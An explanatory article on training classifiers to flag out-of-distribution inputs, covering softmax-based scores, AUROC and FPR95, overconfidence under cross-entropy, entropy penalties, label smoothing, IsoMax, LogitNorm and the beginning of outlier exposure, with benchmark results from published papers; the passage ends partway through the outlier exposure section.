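# Training classifiers to recognise unfamiliar inputs with entropy terms and auxiliary outliers

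## How a classifier's outputs are used to flag unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input is not the kind of data a classifier learned from. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, which normally has no entry for "none of these", so a food classifier that receives a selfie will still name a dish. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives this example and the more serious one of a self-driving system that should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training data.

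An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. In most benchmarks, OOD inputs belong to none of the training classes. The simplest detectors need no second model. They compute a single number, the OOD score, from the classifier's output and flag the input if the score crosses a threshold.

How well this works depends on how well the score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and ordinary classifiers often give confident answers to both. Two changes to training are meant to reduce this problem. One adds an entropy term to the loss. The other, outlier exposure, also trains the classifier on a collection of unrelated inputs and penalises confident predictions on them.

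### From logits to scores

For K classes the last layer of the network produces K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability and becomes the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor.

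Training usually minimises cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_y$ for an input with correct label $y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to $y$. It is near zero when $p_y$ is close to one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, measures how widely the probability is spread over the $K$ classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. Unlike cross-entropy, entropy can be computed for an input whose correct label is unknown.

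Four OOD scores can be computed from these quantities. The oldest in this line of work is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the predicted class, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as a baseline. A low MSP suggests that an input is OOD, as does a high entropy, a low maximum logit (the largest $z_k$), or a high energy score, $E = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

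Three inputs to a three-class classifier show how the scores relate (natural logarithms throughout):

| Logits | Softmax probabilities | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1, 0) | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.06 | 6 | −6.01 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.83 | 2 | −2.41 |
| (12, 7, 6) | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.991 | 0.06 | 12 | −12.01 |

All four scores rank (2, 1, 0) as more OOD-like than (6, 1, 0). Adding 6 to every logit in (6, 1, 0), which gives (12, 7, 6), leaves MSP and entropy unchanged but changes the maximum logit and the energy by 6 each.

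Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that the log of the MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. In the first row, −6.01 + 6 = −0.01, which is the log of 0.991. They prefer energy because the two terms tend to move in opposite directions on familiar inputs, where the maximum logit is high and the energy low, so adding them cancels information that each had alone. However, cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not fix their overall level. Any information the level carries about an input is a by-product of training, and only experiments can show how useful it is.

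### Datasets and kinds of shift

Most of those experiments use a handful of image collections:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, none of them shared with CIFAR-10.
- Tiny ImageNet has 200 of ImageNet's classes at 64×64 pixels, with 100,000 training images.
- SVHN has 32×32 colour images of house numbers, sorted by digit.
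- ImageNet, in its usual version ImageNet-1K, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

A typical test trains a classifier on one dataset and treats another as out-of-distribution (OOD). The difference between the two datasets determines what the test measures. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as airplanes when the classifier was trained only on cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their correct labels among the training classes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred dog, but the standard benchmarks test only whether it flags new classes.

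Benchmarks also grade OOD sets by how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which compares some 40 detection methods under common conditions, counts CIFAR-100 as near-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, since both contain everyday objects, and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also come from the same parent collection and look alike in style, whereas SVHN differs from them in low-level image statistics as well as subject, so a detector can succeed on SVHN without having learned anything about the classes. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found no clean division by meaning and instead sorted the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, counting the harder sets as near-OOD.

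### Why cross-entropy leads to high confidence

The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1$ if k is the correct class and $p_k$ otherwise. For the correct class this is always negative, because a softmax probability is always below 1. Gradient descent therefore keeps pushing the correct logit up and the others down, however good the prediction already is. For example, if the logits are (6, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.009. Doubling the logits to (12, 2, 0) doesn't change the predicted class, but it cuts the loss to about 0.00005.

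Suppose the training set is separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives the correct class the highest logit for every training input. Scaling up the last layer from that setting always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent a linear classifier's weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, presents this result as a canonical example.

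The proof covers deep networks only in special cases, but a convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation behaved much as it predicts. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became far more confident in the mistakes it still made. In practice, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, limits the growth of the weights but does not remove the overconfidence.

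Logits also grow on unfamiliar inputs during training, which hurts detection. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked the length of the logit vector while a network trained on CIFAR-10, and found that it rose for SVHN images as well. They then trained with a loss that divides the logits by their length, so that lengthening the logits no longer lowers the loss. In one pair of images they show, the ordinary network gave a confidence of 1.0 to both the CIFAR-10 photograph and the SVHN house number, while the modified network gave 0.66 to the photograph and 0.14 to the house number.

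Cross-entropy is also summed only over training inputs, so it doesn't constrain the network's output anywhere else, and there the network extrapolates. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows the result for networks built from ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions. When almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters a region where the network is a single linear function. The logit gaps then grow in proportion to the multiplier, and the softmax probability of some class tends to 1.

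Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but a simpler argument does. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider a classifier that has learned to separate cars from trucks. If the features it uses to identify trucks match something in a picture of a dog, it will label the dog a truck with high confidence, because nothing in its training required it to learn features that set dogs apart. They conclude that MSP and related methods measure uncertainty about which training class fits an input, rather than uncertainty about whether any of them does.

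### AUROC and FPR95

The two quantities differ but often go together, and the usual measure of how often is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, MSP, did better than the theory might suggest, with an AUROC of 95% in separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of scenes and 91% for CIFAR-100. Results on language were more mixed. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets and only 61% on weblogs, whose style is closer to newspapers.

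The logit-based scores improve on this mainly when there are many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, found almost no gain from the maximum logit on CIFAR-10 (90.22% against 90.08% for MSP). With Places365, a collection of 365 types of scene, the average went from 76.0% to 85.8%. Their explanation is that large label sets contain near-duplicates. A familiar image may split its probability among several similar classes and get a low MSP, even though its top logit is high. The OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues, who read all three scores from the same networks, are less flattering (AUROC, %):

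| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |

The maximum logit clearly outperforms the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on ImageNet's far-OOD sets, by about four points. The two scores perform about equally on near-OOD inputs, and MSP is slightly better on CIFAR-10. The maximum logit remains a common reference point on ImageNet. For example, the method in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) adds other high logits to it.

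AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector has to use one. Papers therefore also report FPR95, the error rate on one group when the threshold correctly handles 95% of the other, but they disagree about which group is which. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), who introduced outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, measure the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Liu and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, and Li and colleagues instead measure the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs.

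"FPR95" can mean either the share of outliers accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, or the share of ID inputs flagged when 95% of outliers are caught. The two rates can differ greatly. If 90% of outliers look more OOD-like than every ID input and the other 10% look more ID-like than every ID input, the first rate is 10%. The second is 100%, because catching 95% of outliers requires flagging half of the ID-like ones, and a threshold that does so also flags every ID input.

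FPR95 can also improve while AUROC barely changes or gets worse. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues cut the average share of missed outliers from 51.0% to 33.0% by switching from MSP to energy, but AUROC rose by only one point. On Textures, an OOD set of photographs of surface patterns, the share of missed outliers fell from 59.3% to 52.8% and AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

### Lower confidence is not better separation

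AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so applying g to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged. FPR95 also stays the same if g is applied to the threshold too. For example, halving every MSP makes the classifier look much less confident on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't make the detector any better at flagging them.

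MSP can detect OOD inputs even when the classifier is highly confident on them, as long as it is usually more confident on ID inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted class an average probability of 91%. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. A training method that lowers confidence on OOD inputs therefore improves detection only if it lowers confidence on them more than on ID inputs.

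Unlike rescaling the score, rescaling the logits can change how MSP ranks inputs. Logits of (2, 0, 0) give an MSP of 0.787 and (1.4, 0, −10) give 0.802. Doubling every logit changes the MSPs to 0.965 and 0.943, so the first input now has the higher score. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, can therefore alter the AUROC of MSP when there are three or more classes. The effect was small in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where temperature scaling raised near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 76.02% to 77.14%.

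## Adding an entropy term without any outliers

Cross-entropy keeps pushing the correct logit up, however high it already is. The most direct remedy is to add a cost for confidence to the loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtract a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\log p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad \beta > 0$$

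The extra term is called the confidence penalty because it penalises confident predictions, which have low entropy. Much of its appeal is that it needs only the labelled training data.

"Entropy-regularised" can also mean the reverse, since some methods add $+\beta H(p)$ on ID inputs to make predictions there sharper. Semi-supervised learning has long done this with unlabelled inputs. In OOD detection, the hope is that very sharp ID predictions will be easier to distinguish from vague ones on outliers. On a training input that the classifier already gets right, this term reinforces cross-entropy and makes the logits grow faster. The effect of an entropy term therefore depends on its sign and which inputs it applies to. Outlier exposure, for instance, raises entropy only on the outliers.

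### Where the confidence penalty stops

Take a cleanly labelled input, meaning one whose correct label is always $y$. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y] + \beta\, p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every class. For a wrong class that gives $\log p_k = -H - 1/\beta$, so all the wrong classes end up equally probable. For the correct class, writing $p$ for its probability, it gives $\log p = -H + 1/(\beta p) - 1/\beta$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the gap between the correct logit and each of the others:

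$$z_y - z_k = \log p - \log p_k = \frac{1}{\beta p}$$

Under plain cross-entropy this gap grows without limit, and here it stops at a finite value. The gap in turn determines $p$ through the softmax, $p = 1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-1/(\beta p)})$, and exactly one value of $p$ satisfies this equation. With ten classes, the minima of several losses on a clean input are:

| Loss | Probability of the correct class | Logit gap |
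|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | unlimited |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 10.0 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.2 | 0.954 | 5.2 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.9 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 1 | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.5 |
| Focal loss | 1 | unlimited |

The effect of β varies greatly with its value. At 0.1 the ceiling is too high to restrain the classifier much, while at 0.5 the classifier should give a third of the probability to classes that are clearly wrong. The ceiling also depends on the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, β = 0.1 lowers it from 0.9996 to 0.97.

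Pereyra and colleagues chose β for accuracy, and the best value ranged from 0.1 on CIFAR-10 to 2.5 in machine translation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best value was 1.0, at which the ideal prediction gives the right digit a probability of only 0.48. The error rate with that value was 1.17%, against 1.28% with dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off units during training. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding the penalty to dropout cut the error from 7.04% to 6.77%. With augmentation, the penalty didn't help. These gains are modest, and a β tuned for accuracy may not suit detecting unfamiliar inputs.

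They also tried applying the penalty only when the entropy falls below a chosen threshold. This avoids penalising the early phase of training, when predictions are still uncertain, and seemed to speed up convergence, but it adds another parameter to tune.

### Label smoothing and focal loss

Label smoothing changes the target instead of adding a term. The correct class gets a target of $1 - \varepsilon + \varepsilon/K$ and every other class gets $\varepsilon/K$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so with ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the best prediction gives the correct class a probability of 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01.

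Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. Apart from constants, label smoothing mixes $\mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$ into the loss, where $u$ is the uniform distribution, and the confidence penalty adds $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$. The first term grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas the second never exceeds $\log K$, or 2.30 with ten classes. Label smoothing at 0.1 therefore holds confidence down to 0.91, while the confidence penalty at the same nominal strength lets it reach 0.9996.

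Focal loss, $-(1-p_y)^\gamma \log p_y$, came from object detection, where easy examples vastly outnumber hard ones. The factor $(1-p_y)^\gamma$ shrinks the loss on inputs the classifier already gets right. With γ = 2 and $p_y$ = 0.9, the gradient that raises the correct logit is about 35 times smaller than under cross-entropy. This gradient never reaches zero, so focal loss slows the growth of the logits but doesn't bound them.

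For $\gamma \geq 1$, focal loss is an upper bound on the confidence-penalised loss with $\beta = \gamma$. Since $(1-p_y)^\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma p_y$, focal loss is at least $-\log p_y + \gamma p_y \log p_y$. The entropy $H(p)$ is a sum of non-negative terms that includes $-p_y \log p_y$, so this expression is at least $-\log p_y - \gamma H(p)$, which is the confidence-penalised loss. The bound is loose, since the two losses have different minima.

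### When lower confidence changes the ranking

None of these losses contains a term for unfamiliar inputs. Whatever happens to them happens because they pass through the same weights.

Suppose that, under cross-entropy, a familiar ten-class input has a logit gap of 12 and an unfamiliar one a gap of 6. Their MSPs are 0.99994 and 0.978, both high but in the right order. Label smoothing then pulls the familiar input's gap towards 4.5. If the unfamiliar input's gap shrinks by the same factor, to about 2.3, the order stays the same and the detector is about as good as before. But the loss limits the gap only for familiar inputs, so nothing ensures that the other gap shrinks as much. If it only falls to 5, the unfamiliar input's MSP is 0.94 against 0.91 for the familiar one, and the order is reversed.

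Wei and colleagues tested a similar method, training a network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy plus a penalty on the length of the logit vector. Like an entropy term without outliers, this penalty lowers confidence using only ID data. The average length fell from 12.80 to 1.90 on CIFAR-10 images and from 10.91 to 1.74 on SVHN. The logits shrank nearly as much on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones, and the average AUROC of MSP over six OOD sets dropped from 91.55% to 73.27%. Part of that drop may come from poor training, since the network sometimes failed to converge when the penalty was strong.

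### Label smoothing in detection tests

In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several strengths of label smoothing and measured detection AUROC on other image sets. Detection got worse at every strength, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. Moderate smoothing usually improved the same networks' accuracy and calibration (the match between confidence and actual accuracy), so those two measures alone would not have revealed the decline in detection.

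Their explanation is that label smoothing amounts to outlier exposure on the wrong data, since it pulls predictions on ID inputs towards uniform.

However, soft targets are not harmful in themselves. Lee and Cheon also trained student networks, using only ID images, on the predictions of a teacher that had been through outlier exposure. The students had a higher AUROC than the teacher on both SVHN (94.50% against 94.19%) and MNIST (90.95% against 84.28%). These soft targets differ from image to image and evidently carry information that a uniform mixture lacks. But this method still requires outliers to train the teacher.

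*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed mechanism. In selective classification, all inputs belong to the training classes, and the predictions most likely to be wrong, usually those with a low MSP, are rejected. The paper compares the gradient of the smoothed loss with that of cross-entropy. When a training prediction is right, smoothing adds a downward push of $\varepsilon(1 - 1/K)$ on the largest logit. When it is wrong, smoothing adds an upward push of $\varepsilon/K$. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the pushes are 0.09 and 0.01. Smoothing therefore suppresses the largest logit most where the classifier is likely to be right, which makes the scores worse at ranking predictions.

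To see what happens on data that a network fits less well, they mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and kept the 10% of predictions with the highest MSP. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network:

| Training | Sketches among the accepted images | Error rate on those sketches | Error rate on accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.2% |
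| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1,666 | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 2,280 | 24.1% | 3.3% |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.3 | 2,362 | 27.4% | 3.8% |

Unfamiliar-looking images rose in the ranking as smoothing got stronger. Better recognition of the sketches cannot explain this, because the error rate on the accepted sketches rose more than fourfold. A vision transformer, with a quite different architecture, showed the same effect to a lesser degree. The sketches are a covariate shift and not new classes, so this is not a test of OOD detection in the usual sense.

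Smoothing also harmed selective classification outside image classification. When labelling street scenes pixel by pixel, the smoothed network marked part of a pavement as road with very high confidence. The ordinary network made the same mistake with much lower confidence. On film reviews, smoothing lowered the overall error rate but worsened the ranking of right and wrong predictions.

Xia and colleagues repair selective classification with little computation by replacing MSP with a different score. They subtract the mean from the logits and divide the largest one by a norm of the whole vector, choosing the type of norm on validation data. When two inputs have the same MSP, this score is lower for the one with the larger top logit, which smoothed networks more often misclassify. The change brought the smoothed networks close to the ordinary ones and made little difference to the ordinary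 ones. Many public ImageNet recipes, including those for EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, use label smoothing by default, so it's worth checking how a downloaded network was trained before using its scores.

Label smoothing can even help if the detector ignores the softmax. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) scores an input by its distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal layers. Smoothing draws examples of the same class together in those layers and shrinks the distances more for ID inputs than for OOD ones. With SVHN as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, smoothing raised the AUROC of this distance score from 72.2% to 85.5%, compared with 82.1% for the MSP baseline. On MNIST it helped in some pairings and slightly hurt in others. The networks were small and trained for only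 10 or 20 epochs, so modern networks may not show gains of the same size. Still, the result suggests that smoothing harms detection mainly through the logits, and that the layers below can keep the information needed to separate ID from OOD inputs.

### Focal, Brier and generative cross-entropy compared

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, compare several losses with everything else held fixed. One is the Brier loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label (1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere). Expanding the square gives

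$$\sum_k (p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y])^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_k p_k^2$$

The last sum is smallest for a uniform prediction, so the Brier loss includes a kind of confidence penalty, although the full loss is still smallest at $p_y = 1$.

Their own proposal, generative cross-entropy, divides each example's probability by the total that its class receives across the training batch $B$:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_{j \in B} p(y_i \mid x_j)}$$

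An image of a cat therefore gets a low loss only if the classifier gives "cat" a high probability on this image relative to the rest of the batch. Raising the probability of "cat" by the same factor on every image does not lower the loss.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and entropy as the score, the AUROCs over five training runs were (%, with the standard deviation between runs):

| Loss | CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | SVHN (far-OOD) |
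|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.24 ± 0.47 | 88.40 ± 3.43 |
| Focal | 86.36 ± 0.62 | 87.57 ± 3.20 |
| Mean absolute error | 86.18 ± 0.20 | 91.61 ± 1.00 |
| Brier | 86.79 ± 0.17 | 93.84 ± 0.50 |
| Generative cross-entropy | 87.22 ± 0.11 | 94.87 ± 1.33 |

Any gain from focal loss was within the noise. In a separate test on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it had the best calibration of all the losses, which is consistent with the point that better calibration on familiar inputs does not imply better separation from unfamiliar ones. The Brier loss gained more than five points on SVHN but about half a point on CIFAR-100, where even the best loss gained only one point.

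Cross-entropy's result on SVHN varied a good deal between runs. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to individual runs that labelled house numbers very confidently, and they suggest that normalising over the batch discourages such confidence. This is plausible but unproven, because the training batches contain no house numbers and this normalisation is not applied at test time. All the networks were also trained on blended images with blended labels, which is a form of soft labelling, so the cross-entropy row is not quite the plain baseline used in other papers.

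### IsoMax: logits from distances

Another approach leaves the targets alone and changes how the network computes its logits. An ordinary last layer takes a weighted sum of the features, so a longer feature vector in the right direction always gives a larger gap. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) replace this with distances. The network learns one prototype $c_k$ for each class, a point in the space of its features $f(x)$, and training uses the logits

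$$z_k = -s\,\lVert f(x) - c_k \rVert$$

with a fixed scale $s = 10$. They call the resulting loss IsoMax. At test time they drop the scale, setting $s = 1$, and use the entropy of the probabilities as the OOD score.

Suppose an input is 1 unit closer to its own prototype than to each of nine others. In training, the scale multiplies this difference to give a logit gap of 10. The correct class then gets a probability of 0.9996, so the loss is nearly zero and training does little to spread the distances further. Without the scale, the gap is 1, the probability falls to 0.23, and the entropy is 2.23, close to the maximum of 2.30. The method is "entropic" only in that its outputs have high entropy, since its loss contains no entropy term.

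Dropping the scale amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature of 10, which rarely changes the ranking much by itself. The distances probably matter more. By the triangle inequality, a point's distances to two prototypes differ by at most the distance between the prototypes. Without the scale, the logit gap therefore has an upper limit however extreme the features, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it can grow without limit far from the data. This limit keeps confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, though confidence on an unfamiliar input can still be high. In an ablation on SVHN, distances alone (with $s = 1$ throughout) beat the ordinary loss, and training with scales of 3 and 10 improved detection further.

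The published AUROCs for a DenseNet, another convolutional network, separate the effect of the loss from that of the score (%):

| ID and OOD sets | Ordinary loss, MSP | Ordinary loss, entropy | IsoMax, MSP | IsoMax, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 86.6 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 93.5 | 94.2 | 96.8 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 80.1 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 88.6 |
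| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 77.0 | 78.8 | 90.2 | 92.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the loss, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's. In one case, CIFAR-100 with SVHN, detection improved little at a fixed threshold. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images missed 79.4% of the house numbers with the ordinary loss and MSP, and 76.6% with IsoMax and entropy, even though the AUROC rose by 8.5 points.

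Macêdo and colleagues also tried the scale with an ordinary last layer and with cosine similarity, and got lower accuracy or unstable detection. The scale seems to work well only with the distances, and the prototypes have to start at zero for stable results.

### LogitNorm

LogitNorm, the loss of Wei and colleagues that divides the logits by their length, applies cross-entropy to

$$\frac{z}{\tau \lVert z \rVert}$$

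so that every training input has a logit vector of length $1/\tau$. The constant τ needs care. With τ = 1 and ten classes, the loss cannot fall below 0.80 however good the prediction, and training suffers. Their setting for CIFAR-10, τ = 0.04, allows a length of 25, which is enough to bring the loss close to zero. They chose τ with random noise as the stand-in for outliers, so no test data leaked into the choice.

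At test time the detector computes MSP from the raw logits, without the division. These logits had an average length of 1.48 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.49 on SVHN, so the familiar ones were three times as long as the unfamiliar ones, compared with 1.2 times under cross-entropy. Oddly, the loss does not depend on this length, because the division removes it. The separation must be a by-product of training, and the evidence for it is experimental.

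The short logits make the classifier underconfident. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 can give an MSP of at most 0.35, but the classifier is right about 95% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 67 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.4 points, slightly less than the gap for cross-entropy after the same scaling, so anyone who reads the outputs as probabilities needs to apply it.

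In the original tests, the share of outliers missed at 95% ID acceptance fell from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets, and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy barely moved. The gains were uneven, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and the Places365 scenes as outliers the missed share only went from 81.1% to 80.2%. One of the six sets was a resized collection of scenes that Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because visible artefacts make its images easy to spot. The gain on CIFAR-10 doesn't depend on such images, as the OpenOOD results show (AUROC, %):

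| Benchmark | Cross-entropy with MSP | LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 88.03 | 92.33 |
| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 90.73 | 96.74 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 77.76 | 81.53 |
| ImageNet-200, far-OOD | 90.13 | 93.04 |
| ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | 76.02 | 74.62 |
| ImageNet-1K, far-OOD | 85.23 | 91.54 |

ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm brings a large improvement on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. On the full ImageNet, it gains six points on far-OOD inputs but drops by more than one point on near-OOD inputs. The ImageNet-1K figures come from single runs, and where a method had no official ImageNet network, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs. Fine-tuning may be a poor test of a loss function meant to prevent logits from growing, so the small near-OOD drop shouldn't count for much, but the lack of any near-OOD gain is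 harder to discount.

Much of the far-OOD gain on ImageNet is also available without retraining. Using the maximum logit from the ordinary network gives 89.57%. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer at test time, reaches 95.74% on far-OOD inputs and 78.17% on near-OOD inputs, better than LogitNorm on both.

LogitNorm does not combine well with every score either. *T2FNorm* (2023), which proposes normalising the features instead of the logits, reports that a DenseNet trained with LogitNorm did worse than the ordinary network when the detector was DICE, a score that uses only the most influential weights of the last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell in that test, from 94.94% to 94.05%.

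The near-OOD results on ImageNet are probably weak because the classifier hasn't learned features that separate unknown classes from known ones. Rearranging the logits with an entropy term, a distance or normalisation adds no training signal for learning such features.

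## Outlier exposure: the loss, what it estimates and how to run it

Unlike entropy terms and normalised logits, outlier exposure (OE) gives a classifier examples of unfamiliar inputs. It adds auxiliary outliers, which are inputs from outside the training classes, to the training data.

### Where the method came from

The loss was in use before it was called outlier exposure. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) added a term to cross-entropy that pulls predictions on outliers towards the uniform distribution, and called the sum the confidence loss. With SVHN house numbers as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the training outliers, it raised the AUROC of MSP from 65% or less to nearly 100% on three sets of photographs, although the network had trained on only one of them.

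With the two datasets swapped, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with SVHN as its outliers learned to detect SVHN almost perfectly, but its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 31.8%. Both figures are worse than guessing, so the network was already a poor detector, but training on SVHN's house numbers clearly didn't help it detect other unfamiliar photographs. Lee and colleagues' remedy was to train a generative adversarial network alongside the classifier to produce artificial images near the edge of the ID data. They also tuned the weight of the extra term separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 images from that set, so their results don't show how well the method handles unanticipated outliers.

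Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used the same term with real images and called it the entropic open-set loss. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the outliers, and tested it on Devanagari characters. The average entropy of its predictions on these rose from 0.32 to 1.98, out of a possible 2.30. On digits it rose only from 0.015 to 0.050.

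Results were mixed for a larger network trained on the CIFAR-10 classes, with half of CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of unknown images were accepted, then measured the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network both accepted and classified correctly. This share rose from 23.4% to 35.0% when the unknown images came from the other half of CIFAR-100, but fell from 46.0% to 42.8% when they were house numbers.

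Hendrycks and colleagues used the same loss with different data. They took their outliers from very large, varied collections of real images and text, used one fixed weight for all image tasks and another for all text tasks, and kept the OOD test sets out of both training and tuning.

### The loss and its gradients

The OE loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k\right]$$

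where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the labelled data. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the prediction, and the outlier weight λ sets how much it counts. Its smallest value, $\log K$, occurs only when all classes are equally probable. It equals $\log K + \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$, so Lee and colleagues' version, which uses the KL divergence, differs from it only by a constant and has the same gradients.

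Written in logits, the outlier term for one input is

$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

which is easy to compute and avoids taking the log of a probability that has rounded to zero. Like ordinary cross-entropy, this term depends only on the differences between logits.

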